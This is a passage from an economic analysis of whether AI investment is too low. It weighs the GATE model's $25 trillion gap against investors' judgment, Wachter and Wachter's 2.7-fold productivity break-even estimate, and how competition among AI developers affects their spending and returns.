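Potlogea and Ho think the gap is at least some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, though they add that this has to be weighed against AI's harms. They base this view on the enormous value of automating work and on growth results that held up under many changes to GATE's assumptions. Investors can also all be wrong together, so their not spending $25 trillion doesn't prove that spending it would be a mistake.

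The case against GATE is that investors have a lot of money at stake and can see practical limits that the model omits. Wachter and Wachter estimate what investors must believe to justify the spending planned through 2027. Assuming the last dollar invested just breaks even, they find that productivity in the AI sector must rise about 2.7-fold. Without further booms, this rise adds a total of about 5 percentage points to economic growth by 2030, whereas GATE predicts 23% growth in 2027 alone.

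That estimate isn't independent evidence of what AI will do. The 2.7-fold figure is too high if companies are spending partly to take customers from each other, because their investment then reflects more than the technology's productivity. If they can't borrow as much as they would like, the figure is too low. Still, the estimate shows that companies don't have to believe GATE's forecast to spend as much as they do now.

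The $25 trillion figure is weak evidence of underinvestment because so much of it comes from adjustment costs that recent prices contradict. But correcting those costs would make each dollar buy more compute, which strengthens the case for investing if GATE is right about automation, so the correction would not show that current spending is high enough. The stronger objection is that GATE assumes enough compute is certain to automate all work. Most of the return depends on that assumption, and investors have good reason to doubt it.

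Competing companies can also invest more than would maximise their joint profit but still less than would be best for society. Suppose five developers capture 20% of the benefits of AI and θ is 0.5. By the earlier formula, they spend 3.2 times as much as would maximise their joint profit, but only 13% of what the planner would spend. They earn about $1.11 for each dollar they invest, while a single owner, who would invest less, would earn $2. Low profits at AI companies are therefore not evidence that society is getting too little for the money, and shareholders could lose money even when more investment would benefit society.
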